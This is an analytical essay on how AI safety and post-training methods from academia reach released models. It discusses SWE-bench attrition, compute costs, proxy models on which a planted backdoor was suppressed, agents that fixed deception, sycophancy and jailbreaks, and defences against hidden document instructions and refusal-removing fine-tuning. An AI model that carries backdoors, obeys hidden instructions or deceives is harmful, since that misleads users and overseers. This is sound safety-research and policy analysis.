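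Software projects come closest to recording all of this, but most of their material is unusable. SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, started with about 90,000 pull requests. Only 11,407 had been merged, had a linked issue and changed a test. About 80 percent of those wouldn't run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had 93 programmers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken. At those rates, 1,000 pull requests yield about six sound tasks. Safety tasks are even harder, because no test suite can determine whether a refusal was justified.

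Computing power is getting scarcer for academics. Lambert compares post-training now with pretraining at the start of 2023, and thinks money and commitment could solve the problem. Costs are rising partly because the tasks have become longer. In one day of data from a Microsoft production run, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took seven minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93. If each minute costs the same, the budget for 1,000 mathematics or science attempts buys about 75 software engineering attempts.

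Shared projects can spread that cost. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project with non-profit funding. Marin publishes its code, data and experiments, including more than 100 post-trained versions of the model. Researchers from UC Berkeley and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, with no formal tie to the project, trained Snowball to work better in a terminal and to correct its own mistakes. University researchers can therefore apply their methods directly to a large model. Feuer puts Snowball nine to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of its size, so it may not show the failures that leading developers now face.

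Maintainers' time is probably the cheapest thing to buy. In Pan's data, 14 of the 28 unsuccessful pull requests got no reply from anyone but the proposer, compared with 17 of the 88 successful ones. Paid reviewers could answer the neglected requests. That alone would help few methods, because people had proposed adding fewer than 50 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included.

Developers have been disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to 40. They want funders to pay for researchers' access to current models and to require grantees to report exactly which model and settings they tested. These changes would improve academic papers but wouldn't make developers disclose anything.

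*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring each company that releases a frontier model to also release a small version, trained on the same data and with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters, so that outsiders can develop safety methods on it. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers took a correction to a model's activations, learned on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and transferred it to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the larger models, the correction cut the rate at which a planted backdoor fired from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent.

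This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that methods carry over to models hundreds of times larger. SimPO went from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. The estimated cost of $92,759 for an 8-billion-parameter model also looks far too low for a model trained on as much data as DeepSeek-V4, which used 33 trillion tokens. The estimate allows 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training run. That would cover about 170 billion tokens, assuming about six operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations a second per GPU. Training on 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $13.5 million at the same hourly price, which a large company could still afford.

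Developers of open-weight models would probably help more by releasing checkpoints from before and after safety training. Outsiders already have the final weights but need the earlier ones for comparison. Ai2 made this comparison possible for Goodfire by publishing its checkpoints and preference data.

Strauss and colleagues instead ask for access to logs from deployed systems, with legal protection for the companies and researchers involved. This suits a service that one company runs. Once a model's weights are public, many operators hold the logs, or no logs exist, so researchers would have to ask the large hosting services.

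Buyers could also require a developer to state its safety methods and publish test results from before and after safety training. Procurement rules work best where good methods exist but only some developers use them, as with filters that keep child sexual abuse material out of training data. They don't affect developers who don't want the contract, and many users of open-weight models never buy anything.

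### Where the views part

The disagreement is mainly about why good safety methods go unused. If researchers choose the wrong problems, they should choose different ones. If developers don't want the methods, researchers need either public pressure or results that are useful to other people. Shared data and paid reviewers help only if developers would use the methods once they could find and test them.

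The evidence suggests that different methods reach released models, or fail to, for different reasons. Stability fixes can reach frameworks within days, so methods can spread quickly when developers want them. Thorough data filtering is inexpensive and did well in tests, yet no large developer is known to have filtered as thoroughly, which suggests that their incentives to do so are weak. Tamper-resistant training doesn't work well enough yet.

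A trial could distinguish between the second and third explanations. A funder could pick 40 safety methods that have passed an outside test, pay engineers to add 20 of them, chosen at random, to the main frameworks, then track which ones developers report using. If nobody used those 20, access to code would not be the main obstacle.

### When methods are cheap and tests are not

All three views assume that good methods take researchers a long time to produce, which may no longer be true. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents did the research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

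Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 0.4, 0.4 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve performance on every benchmark.

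For all ten failures, the agents' top methods outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each of the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had supplied ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, or about five points if the noise has a standard deviation of two points.

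The volume of the agents' work is harder to dispute, since they produced 1,601 methods, about as many as the 1,598 general methods that Pan found in 18 months of papers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Many of the agents' methods were similar, and 98 percent of those for sycophancy built on the same published approach. But most of the human papers are also variations on one method, GRPO, so this similarity is only a weak argument in favour of the human research.

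The experiment's testing was weak. It rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods passed even though they lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Few developers would accept such losses. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, where checking one method could take many long runs.

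A rough calculation shows why more methods won't help much. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 new methods would improve a large model, and a cheap test passes 80 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the rest. It passes 16 good methods and 49 bad ones. If there is money to test ten of these 65 at large scale, two or three will probably work.

| Change | Methods that pass the cheap test | Good methods found in ten large tests |
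| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65 | 2.5 |
| Ten times as many methods | 650 | 2.5 |
| Cheap test passes 1 percent of bad methods instead of 5 | 26 | 6.2 |

Improving the cheap test more than doubles the yield, but increasing the number of methods tenfold does not raise it. Under these assumptions, the next grant should fund independent replication, larger test sets or runs on bigger models before another new loss function.

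Published research may still be useful to the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the best result fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement. They ran each condition only once, but if the effect is real, a paper could influence a model through an agent that reads it, even if no developer does.

Companies can use such agents too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which brought that version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. As companies automate more of this work, they become more likely to find a given method without outside help.

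### Comparing two projects

A funder can put these considerations into one formula:

added value = chance of uptake × effect if used × (1 − chance that a company would have done it anyway)

Suppose a funder is comparing two projects that cost the same, and measures their effect in serious incidents prevented. The first trains models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, which protects paying customers, and OpenAI and NVIDIA already work on it. The second tries to make refusals survive further training, which mostly protects people other than those customers. The numbers in this example are invented, but the chances of uptake are close to the rates of framework inclusion for papers with and without a large model.

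| | Hidden instructions | Lasting refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of uptake | 15% | 3% |
| Incidents prevented if used | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that a company would do it anyway | 80% | 10% |
| Added value | 0.30 | 1.08 |

The project with a fifth of the chance of uptake has more than three times the estimated value, but changing any one of several guesses reverses the result.

| Change to one assumption | Hidden instructions | Lasting refusals |
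| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals keep a quarter of their effect under attack | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chance of uptake for lasting refusals is 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| A company would probably develop lasting refusals anyway (80%) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| A company probably wouldn't work on hidden instructions (20%) | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The first change is the most worrying, because existing defences did so badly in *TamperBench*. The figures also overstate uptake, because it is easier to get a technique into a framework than into a released model. Even when a company would have solved the problem anyway, it would often have done so later. If the delay would have been six months, the project's benefit is those six months of protection.

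The formula leaves out benefits that don't depend on uptake. Suppose the work on lasting refusals also produces a tampering test that outside evaluators would use on new models, and the funder values that test at 0.5. The project then comes out ahead under every assumption in the table, even if the defence itself is unlikely ever to reach a released model.
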